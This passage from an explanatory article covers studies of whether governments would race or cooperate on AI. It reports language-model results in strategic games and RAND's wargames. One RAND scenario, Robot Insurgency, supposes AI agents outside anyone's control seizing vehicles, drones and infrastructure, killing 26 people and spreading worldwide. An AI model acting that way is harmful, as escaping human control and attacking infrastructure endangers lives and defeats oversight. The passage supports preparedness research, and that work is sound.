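One explanation is that a story about autonomous weapons brings in people outside the game, whose suffering the payoffs leave out. A model that gives weight to that suffering has different preferences from the minister in the scenario, so it isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Real officials might also care about things the payoffs leave out. But the models may just have learned to give responsible-sounding answers to stories about weapons.

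*GT-HarmBench* also tests ways to improve the results, using six of the models. Across all the games, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time without help. A trusted mediator who privately advised both players raised this by 31 percentage points. Messages and binding contracts helped less overall, and they made clashes more common in Chicken, from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The models often went straight ahead when told that the other side would give way, and so did their opponents. In a stag hunt, the same message would encourage restraint, so a government that offers reassurance needs some idea of which game its rival thinks it is playing.

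Newer models have since replaced most of these and may play differently. *AI Arms and Influence* also found systematic differences between models in simulated nuclear crises, and warns that the course of a crisis could depend on which systems the two sides deploy.

### Officials and experts in role-playing games

Role-playing exercises use people who know more about AI or government, but they lack the fixed payoffs that make an experiment easy to interpret. Axios reports that a group of academics has been developing one of these exercises, Intelligence Rising, since 2019. Its facilitators ran 43 games in about four years. According to Axios, the project supports the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology, and governments in the game have sometimes attacked whoever is ahead. However, some racing is likely in any case because the game was designed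 to explore it.

RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In a typical one, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, most often playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They respond to a crisis and then to a second development that usually makes things worse. Nobody plays China, so the exercises show how Americans might react to a Chinese move, but not whether the two countries would race or make a deal.

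In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. An American company then says that it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies.

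People who had read the same briefing disagreed about how to weigh the prize against the danger, the trade-off that separates a Prisoner's Dilemma from a stag hunt in the formal models. A government's choice could therefore depend on which people make the decision.

A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control did it and are spreading around the world. RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025 with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

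In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the players' view of China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If Beijing had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with Beijing quickly to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

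RAND's accounts of the two scenarios include the players' arguments but not how many players wanted to race, negotiate or fight. RAND plans to look for trends once it has run each scenario often enough. Rich Girven writes in the newsletter of RAND's AGI programme that the purpose of the scenarios is preparedness rather than prediction.

Still, these players are much closer to the people who would make the decision than the online volunteers are, and their reasoning may be more useful than their conclusions. Most two-by-two models assume that each government knows what it would gain or lose from each outcome. But in Robot Insurgency, the players couldn't decide whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner until someone had traced the attack, and many doubted that the United States could trace it fast enough.
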